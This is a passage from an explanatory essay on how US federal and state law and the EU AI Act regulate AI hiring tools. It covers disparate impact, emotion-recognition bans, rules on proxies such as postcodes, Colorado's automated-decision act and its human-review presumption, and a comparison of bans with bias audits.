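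On this reading, aptitude tests, SAT scores, background checks and high-school graduation requirements are presumed to be related to the job. Only practices with "no plausible job-relatedness" can create liability. The employer in *Griggs* lost over a diploma requirement, but the Office of Legal Counsel argues that the facts of that case pointed to a serious risk of intentional discrimination, because the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect.

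Plausibility is a much weaker standard than validity. The vendor of the handwriting software could argue that careful people write neatly, which sounds plausible but is not evidence that the software picks better workers. Under a plausibility standard, the employer would no longer have to show a correlation with performance, though a court might still find the tool arbitrary.

The Office also objects to the burden of validation. It counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 19 for a content study and 25 for a construct study, and argues that these requirements discourage employers from trying new methods. The burden is real, but the guidelines reduce it. Employers with up to 100 workers can keep simpler records, and an employer can rely on a vendor's study if the jobs are similar and the study meets the guidelines' other conditions.

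The Office rejects the reply that employers need to validate a test only when it has an adverse impact. It argues that employers have to study race to find out whether it does, and that virtually every practice has some adverse impact on some group. The first point is correct, but the second is true only if any gap counts as adverse impact, and the guidelines ask for a substantial one. In the pymetrics data, fewer than one in six positions showed adverse impact against Asian, Black, Hispanic or white applicants after the statistical correction.

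The opinion also calls racial categories such as "Asian" and "Hispanic" overbroad and arbitrary, and concludes that government should not require employers to consider them. But auditors need categories of some kind to detect a disparity.

Kim and Johnson reply that Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute. Their reply is especially strong against the Office's demand that any alternative practice be equally effective, including in cost. The Office cites *Wards Cove* for this demand, but Congress tied the meaning of "alternative employment practice" to the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before the Supreme Court decided that case. The Office has a partial answer, because *Wards Cove* took the requirement from a 1988 opinion, but only four justices had joined that part of the opinion.

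Other critics are more concerned with the consequences. *DOJ Deems EEOC Protection Against Worker Discrimination Is Unconstitutional* (Hill, 2026) reports that civil rights advocates fear Black workers and other marginalised groups will find discrimination harder to prove. The Leadership Conference's *When Machines Discriminate* (2026), published before the DOJ opinion, argues that disparate impact is critical to holding AI to account. Its case is strong for hiring tools, because a doctrine based on probable intent would miss most proxies that a model picks up from old data.

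### What employers and states do next

Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains that the opinion binds only the EEOC, but Crowell & Moring, in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), expects employers to try using the government's arguments in court. The opinion does not address federal age law, so it does not affect the age claim against Workday.

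States had begun adding their own protections before the opinion appeared. In December 2025 New York wrote disparate impact into its human rights law, and New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules that cover automated hiring tools. An employer that recruits in several states may therefore have to keep testing its software whatever the EEOC does.

The opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to test, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). Suppose an employer finds that its tool has a ratio of 0.6 for Black applicants and switches to a version with a ratio of 0.85. The EEOC's earlier guidance encouraged this. But the Office of Legal Counsel considers even a neutral change intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. That could include pymetrics' routine search for models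 that met the four-fifths rule. *Ricci* itself offers employers some protection, because the Supreme Court said in that case that, before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it to be fair to people of every race.

Evidence of validity helps the employer on either reading. It supports the business necessity claim that the statute requires, and it more than meets the looser standard in the opinion. An employer could therefore have a good legal reason to follow the psychologists' Principles even if the federal guidelines disappear.

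## Laws that ban inferences or name proxies

US hiring standards mostly let employers use an unproven tool if it rejects every group at a similar rate, but some lawmakers have tried other approaches. The European Union bans employers from using software to infer people's emotions, whether or not the software is biased. Illinois and California name proxies in their discrimination rules. Colorado planned to make employers assess their tools for discrimination, but instead gave rejected applicants a right to an explanation and a human review.

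### The European ban on reading emotions

The EU AI Act of 2024 bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act's preamble raises serious concerns about the science behind these systems. The EU banned the whole class instead of judging each system's validity, so a vendor can't escape the ban by showing that its nervousness score has an impact ratio of 1, or even that the score is accurate.

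The Act refers to the workplace, where applicants do not yet work. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission interpreted "workplace" broadly and listed emotion recognition during recruitment among the banned uses. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but this reading makes sense because applicants are usually less able than employees to refuse.

The ban covers only the inference of emotions or intentions from biometric data, which describes a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as their face, voice or way of moving. Pain and tiredness do not count as emotions. A system may detect an obvious expression or a raised voice, provided it does not infer an emotion from it.

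No fine against a hiring vendor under this ban appears to be public as of early December 2026. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority used older law to fine Budapest Bank 250 million forints, roughly €700,000, over similar software that analysed recorded customer calls for signs of emotion.

### Where the emotion ban stops

Small differences in what a tool infers, or in the data it uses, can decide whether the ban applies.

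| What the tool does | Banned in hiring? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores nervousness from the voice | Yes | It infers an emotion from biometric data |
| Scores conscientiousness from video | Probably not | Conscientiousness is a personality trait, not an emotion |
| Reads mood from the words of a typed answer | No | The words are not biometric data |
| Reads mood from typing rhythm | Yes | The way someone types is biometric data |
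| Counts smiles | Probably not | It detects an expression without interpreting it |

The vendor of the nervousness tool could rename its score "fluency" and base it on the number of pauses. Software that only counts pauses probably falls outside the ban. But if the vendor tells recruiters in the manual that pauses reveal anxiety, the tool is still inferring an emotion. A regulator would therefore need to see the manual and sales material as well as the code.

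The conscientiousness tool is harder to classify. If it labels a candidate "bored" and then lowers the conscientiousness score, the label breaks the ban. But a neural network can compute the score directly from the video without labeling the candidate bored, and a regulator would struggle to prove that it had inferred an emotion.

The ban doesn't closely match the strength of the evidence for each tool. Inferring conscientiousness from a face needs at least as much justification as inferring nervousness, since a personality trait is supposed to last for years and the video shows only a few minutes. A program could also wrongly infer sadness from the typed sentence "I was responsible for closing the branch," and the ban would not cover it.

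HireVue's current software, which transcribes answers and scores their content, also appears to fall outside the ban unless it uses the voice to infer emotions. HireVue could probably still defend counting smiles for customer-facing jobs, as it once did, provided employers did not use the smiles to rate candidates' happiness.

### Guessing race from a face or voice

A separate ban covers systems that use biometric data to infer an individual's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. It would apply to a hiring tool that guessed applicants' race from video, but not to one that guessed their sex, age or disability, because these are not on the list. Data protection and discrimination law would still apply to the second tool.

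The ban also doesn't cover guesses based on names, because a name is not biometric data. An EU regulator would have to use data protection law against that practice, as the UK regulator did.

The ban leaves some audits possible because it exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired biometric datasets. The Commission's guidelines give the example of labelling data so that a hiring algorithm does not disadvantage an ethnic group. A developer might therefore label a set of interview recordings by apparent race to check whether its software works equally well for everyone, though the labels could still be wrong.

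### What other recruitment tools must do from December 2027

The EU classes most other hiring tools as "high-risk", which means vendors may sell them if they fulfil certain duties. The category includes software that targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates. It therefore covers outreach tools, which New York's audit law leaves out.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the digital omnibus, a set of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed them to December 2, 2027. The vendor's duties generally don't apply to a tool already on the market by then unless its design later changes significantly.

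Vendors will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation, examine their data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and design the tool so that a person can oversee it. They may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Employers will have to tell applicants that they are using the tool and assign trained people to oversee it.

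Two of the duties come close to requiring evidence of validity. The vendor must achieve a level of accuracy appropriate to the tool's purpose and state that level in the instructions. Its data practices must also cover its assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". This second duty resembles the "assumption" entry in Sloane and colleagues' matrix. The vendor of a conscientiousness score would have to write down why it thinks a video contains information about conscientiousness.

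But the vendor chooses the measure of accuracy. It could report that its conscientiousness score agrees with recruiters' ratings 85% of the time, which would not show that recruiters can judge conscientiousness. The vendor of a recruitment tool also normally assesses its own compliance, with no outside auditor. The duties will produce a written claim that a regulator can challenge, which is more than New York requires, but they rely on someone to challenge it.

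### Postcodes and video interviews in Illinois

Illinois addresses proxies more directly. Since January 1, 2026, an amendment to its Human Rights Act has barred employers from using zip codes (US postcodes) as a proxy for a protected category when they use AI in recruitment or other employment decisions. The amendment also bars AI use that has the effect of discriminating, and requires employers to give notice that they are using AI.

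The rule on discriminatory effects could already apply to the postcode tool in the earlier example of a segregated city. The ban on using postcodes matters more when a tool's effects cancel out and leave an impact ratio of 1, because an applicant from a penalised postcode could still cite the tool's use of a forbidden input.

A ban on one proxy does not cover others. A vendor that deletes the postcode could keep the applicant's school or distance from the office, which may carry much of the same information. The act also does not explain when an employer uses a postcode "as a proxy". An employer that uses postcodes to reject people with a two-hour commute may care only about punctuality. Whether that counts as using a proxy could depend on whether the word is read in Hellman's statistical or intentional sense.

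Illinois had already regulated video interviews. Its law, in force since 2020, requires employers to explain to applicants how the AI works and which general types of characteristics it evaluates, and to obtain their consent. Grenier and Chartier-Edwards (2024), in *Automated hiring platforms as mythmaking machines and their symbolic economy*, expected the law to be difficult to apply because such systems are opaque. They collected well over 100 Reddit posts about HireVue in February 2023 and found applicants exchanging guesses about how its software judged them. The posts show that some applicants understood little about the process, but they don't test the Illinois law, since most came from a forum for complaints about recruitment and the writers could have lived anywhere.

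An employer could comply by telling applicants that software will assess their dependability from their words and voice. The employer would not have to show that dependability can be assessed this way.

A 2022 amendment added a reporting requirement that is closer to an audit. Employers that rely only on AI analysis of a video to choose whom to interview in person must report to the state each year the race and ethnicity of the people they select and reject. An employer can avoid this duty by having a recruiter take part in the choice. The law sets no specific penalty for breaking any of these rules.

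### California's definition of a proxy

California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 1, 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic or category "closely correlated" with a protected one. The definition is statistical, so an applicant does not have to prove that the employer meant to discriminate or that the correlation came from past injustice.

The regulations set no threshold for a close correlation, and the usual measure of correlation can mislead when a disability is rare. In the postcode example, the correlation between postcode and race is 0.6. In the example of the tool that failed people for long pauses, the correlation between pausing and stammering is only about 0.31, so a court that looked only for a high correlation could miss that pausing is a proxy for stammering.

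The definition also covers some genuine qualifications, such as fluent Spanish for a job that involves speaking it. Under the regulations, using a proxy is unlawful only if it discriminates, and the employer can still raise the usual defences, such as showing that the requirement is necessary for the job.

These rules do not require employers to test their tools for bias, but evidence of testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to a discrimination claim and to the employer's defence. The quality, scope, date and results of the tests are also relevant, as is what the employer did about the results. An employer that relied on a pooled audit covering mostly other companies' jobs would have weak evidence. An employer that found a ratio of 0.6 and kept using the tool might have a weaker defence than if it had not tested at all.

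This gives employers a reason to disclose their results, which New York's small fines have not done. It may also discourage claims of legal privilege like the one that let Workday keep its bias-testing data secret, since an employer can hardly rely on a test it refuses to show. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reported in July that lawmakers were advancing further testing and transparency requirements for employers and developers.

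### A privacy rule that depends on whether the tool works

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which take effect on January 1, 2027, give employers an unusual incentive to check whether their hiring tools are valid. Businesses that let software make a hiring decision without human involvement must generally offer applicants either an alternative process or an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, an employer is exempt if it uses the tool solely to assess someone's ability to do the job and the tool works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating.

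The handwriting software in the earlier example would therefore not qualify, even though it shows no disparity. Few US rules on hiring tools give validity any legal effect when the groups' results are equal.

The incentive is limited because the rules cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million. The rules also do not apply if a person who understands the output reviews it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. An employer can therefore keep using an unproven tool by adding such a review.

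### California's ban on emotion recognition at work

California has also adopted a narrower version of the European ban. Employment Practices Solutions' *California Passes New AI Regulations for the Workplace* (2026) lists AB 1883 among the state's new laws and describes it as a ban on AI surveillance tools that infer emotions or collect "neural data", with penalties of $500 per violation. Some employers are exempt, including those developing products for national security or defence.

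The legislature narrowed the bill before passing it. The May version, as described in the California State Assembly's *AB 1883* (2026), would also have barred employers from using surveillance tools to make inferences from workers' gait. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance of Employees*, the final bill covers only AI tools for emotion recognition or neural data collection.

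It is unclear whether the ban protects applicants. The May version concerned tools that employers use "on workers", and Employment Practices Solutions describes remedies for employees. Someone who records a video interview at home does not yet work for the employer, and the recording is not workplace surveillance in the ordinary sense. But the ban refers to an individual's emotional state, and a court might read it broadly, as the Commission read "workplace" in the EU. Until a court or the state's labour commissioner settles this, applicants cannot rely on the law.

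It is also unclear what counts as neural data. HR Brew's *California lawmakers look to curb use of emotional AI at work* lists facial expressions and voice characteristics as examples of it. On that reading, a tool that scored conscientiousness from a face could break the law without inferring any emotion. That reading may be too broad, because the law's definition concerns measurements of the nervous system, and California's privacy law, which uses the same term, excludes data inferred from non-neural information.

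### How Colorado gave up its duty to assess discrimination

Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, never took effect. It would have required developers and employers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and employers to have a risk management programme and carry out regular impact assessments of their high-risk systems. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in court, and the US Justice Department joined the case, arguing that a duty to mitigate algorithmic discrimination violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, according to Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026).

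On May 14, 2026, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. It removed the algorithmic discrimination duties at the centre of xAI's lawsuit (National Law Review, 2026), along with the duties of reasonable care and impact assessment. Existing discrimination law still applies, but the new act doesn't require anyone to calculate an impact ratio or search for proxies.

The replacement, which applies from January 1, 2027, relies on disclosure and individual rights instead. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), developers must tell employers about a tool's intended uses, the categories of data they trained it on and its known limitations. Employers must notify applicants that they use such a tool and, within 30 days of rejecting someone, describe the part it played. The applicant can then correct factual errors and ask for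 a meaningful human review.

The duty to disclose *known* limitations could give vendors a reason not to test for them. A vendor that has never tested whether its scores stay the same for the same person may have no known limitation to report. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) raised this gap in August by inviting comments on whether developers should have to disclose their tests and results, or disclose that they had done none.

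The right of correction also doesn't cover inferences. As Zweifel-Keegan points out, people can correct inaccurate data but not opinions, predictions or scores. An applicant could fix a wrong graduation date but could not dispute a conscientiousness score of 32 out of 100 as a factual error. The applicant could challenge the score only through human review, and the reviewer may have no evidence about whether the score means anything.

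According to Holland & Knight (2026), the act sets out how courts should divide fault between developers and employers when a tool discriminates, and it voids contract clauses that indemnify a party for its own discriminatory use of a tool. A vendor therefore can't require its customers to cover the cost of discrimination that the vendor caused.

### When a human review counts

The Colorado act covers tools that "materially influence" a decision, and in August the Department of Law was considering two ways to define that phrase. One would include any score with more than a trivial effect, even if other factors mattered more, while the other would include a score only if it was a substantial factor.

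The Attorney General adopted rules on November 19, 2026. Staney (2026) quotes their central presumption in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*. If a tool ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a person, and the employer reviews the output before or during the decision, the output is presumed to have materially influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so.

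In the rules' example, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees an AI score. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of that review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without checking anything else cannot rebut it.

New York's law appears to exempt a score that carries the same weight as an interview. In Colorado, that score would count as influential until the employer showed otherwise. Showing this may take a lot of time. Reading 200 CVs for five minutes each takes almost 17 hours, and employers often buy these tools to avoid that work.

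The rules also treat a decision that departs from the tool's output as evidence of independence. This is reasonable but incomplete, since a recruiter may judge independently and still agree with a score because both are right. An employer could get better evidence by hiding scores at random. If recruiters advance 35 of 100 low-scoring candidates when they cannot see the score, and 15 of 100 similar candidates when they can, the score is affecting decisions, even if the recruiters believe it isn't.

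If an employer rebuts the presumption, the act does not cover its tool for that decision, and applicants lose the explanation and the right to a second review. This is sensible if the first review was independent, but less so if the employer merely kept good records.

The second review may also come too late for applicants. The employer has 30 days to send the explanation and, after a request, 45 days to complete a review. Someone rejected on March 1 might hear about the tool on March 31, ask for a review that day and receive the result on May 15, when another person may already have the job. A human must do the review, because the rules bar AI from assisting in it.

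### Why Colorado cannot yet enforce its law

Only the Attorney General can enforce the act, and until 2030 a company generally gets 60 days to fix a violation before the Attorney General can sue. The Attorney General promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that such a promise does not bind future decisions, and asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the start of the duties.

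A court order gives companies more protection than that promise. Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026) reports that the order of April 27, 2026 suspends enforcement until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, and that xAI must file the request within 28 days of the final adoption of the rules. The order also covers the replacement law. If the 28 days run from November 19, xAI must file by December 17, but Staney reports that the adopted rules were not yet final in early December.

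Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the order shields companies from investigation and penalties for alleged violations up to the 14th day after the ruling. An employer that ignores the act in January 2027 may therefore never be investigated or penalized for it, even if Colorado wins the case.

### Bans compared with audits

A ban is easier to apply than an audit. To enforce the European ban, a regulator has to establish that a tool infers emotions from biometric data. The regulator does not need applicants' race, a large sample, performance ratings or an agreed correlation with job performance. It can act against a small employer with 20 applicants, too few for an impact ratio to mean much.

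Banning an inference in hiring may remove something useful, but the loss is probably small when the inference is weak and better methods exist. Suppose an emotion score correlated at 0.10 with job performance and was unrelated to the results of a structured interview, which correlate at 0.42. Using both would raise the correlation only to about 0.43. Employers would therefore lose little accuracy if a regulator banned the score by mistake, whereas permitting a worthless score would let them reject people for no reason.

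That argument would not justify banning ability tests or structured interviews, which have far more evidence behind them. It also depends on current research. If someone found a reliable way to infer a job-relevant emotion, the European ban would still apply until lawmakers changed it. Vendors would also have little reason to look for such a method while the ban was in force.

Relabelling is a more immediate problem, as the US ban on lie detectors shows. In 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using polygraphs and similar devices on applicants. Many employers switched to written honesty questionnaires, which the federal law does not cover. This substitute was better than might be expected, since Sackett and colleagues estimate that such questionnaires correlate at 0.31 with job performance. But the ban did not require evidence for substitutes, so employers could equally have switched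 to a method with none.

Massachusetts defined a lie detector by its purpose, and the definition included written tests. An applicant in the state sued the pharmacy chain CVS, alleging that it had used HireVue interviews and facial analysis to assess his honesty. A federal judge let the claim proceed in February 2024, but the parties settled before any court decided whether the software was a lie detector. A definition based on purpose is harder to evade by changing the technology, but a vendor can still change the purpose it advertises, for example from "integrity" to "culture fit".

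Audits work better than these laws when a vendor relabels a tool's output, because audits measure results. The postcode tool's impact ratio is the same whether the vendor calls its output "reliability" or "local knowledge". Audits can also uncover proxies that legislators didn't think to name. But auditors usually don't question the tool's purpose, so they compare how many men and women a program rates as calm without checking whether it can detect calmness.

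For tools between these two cases, lawmakers could put the burden of proof on vendors. Before selling a tool that scores personality from video, a vendor would have to show that the scores are stable, measure the named trait and predict performance in the relevant jobs. An independent reviewer would check the evidence, and a bias audit would follow once employers had enough results. The EU's high-risk duties come closest to this. They will require vendors to document their assumptions and accuracy before sale, but they let each vendor decide whether its own evidence is good enough.
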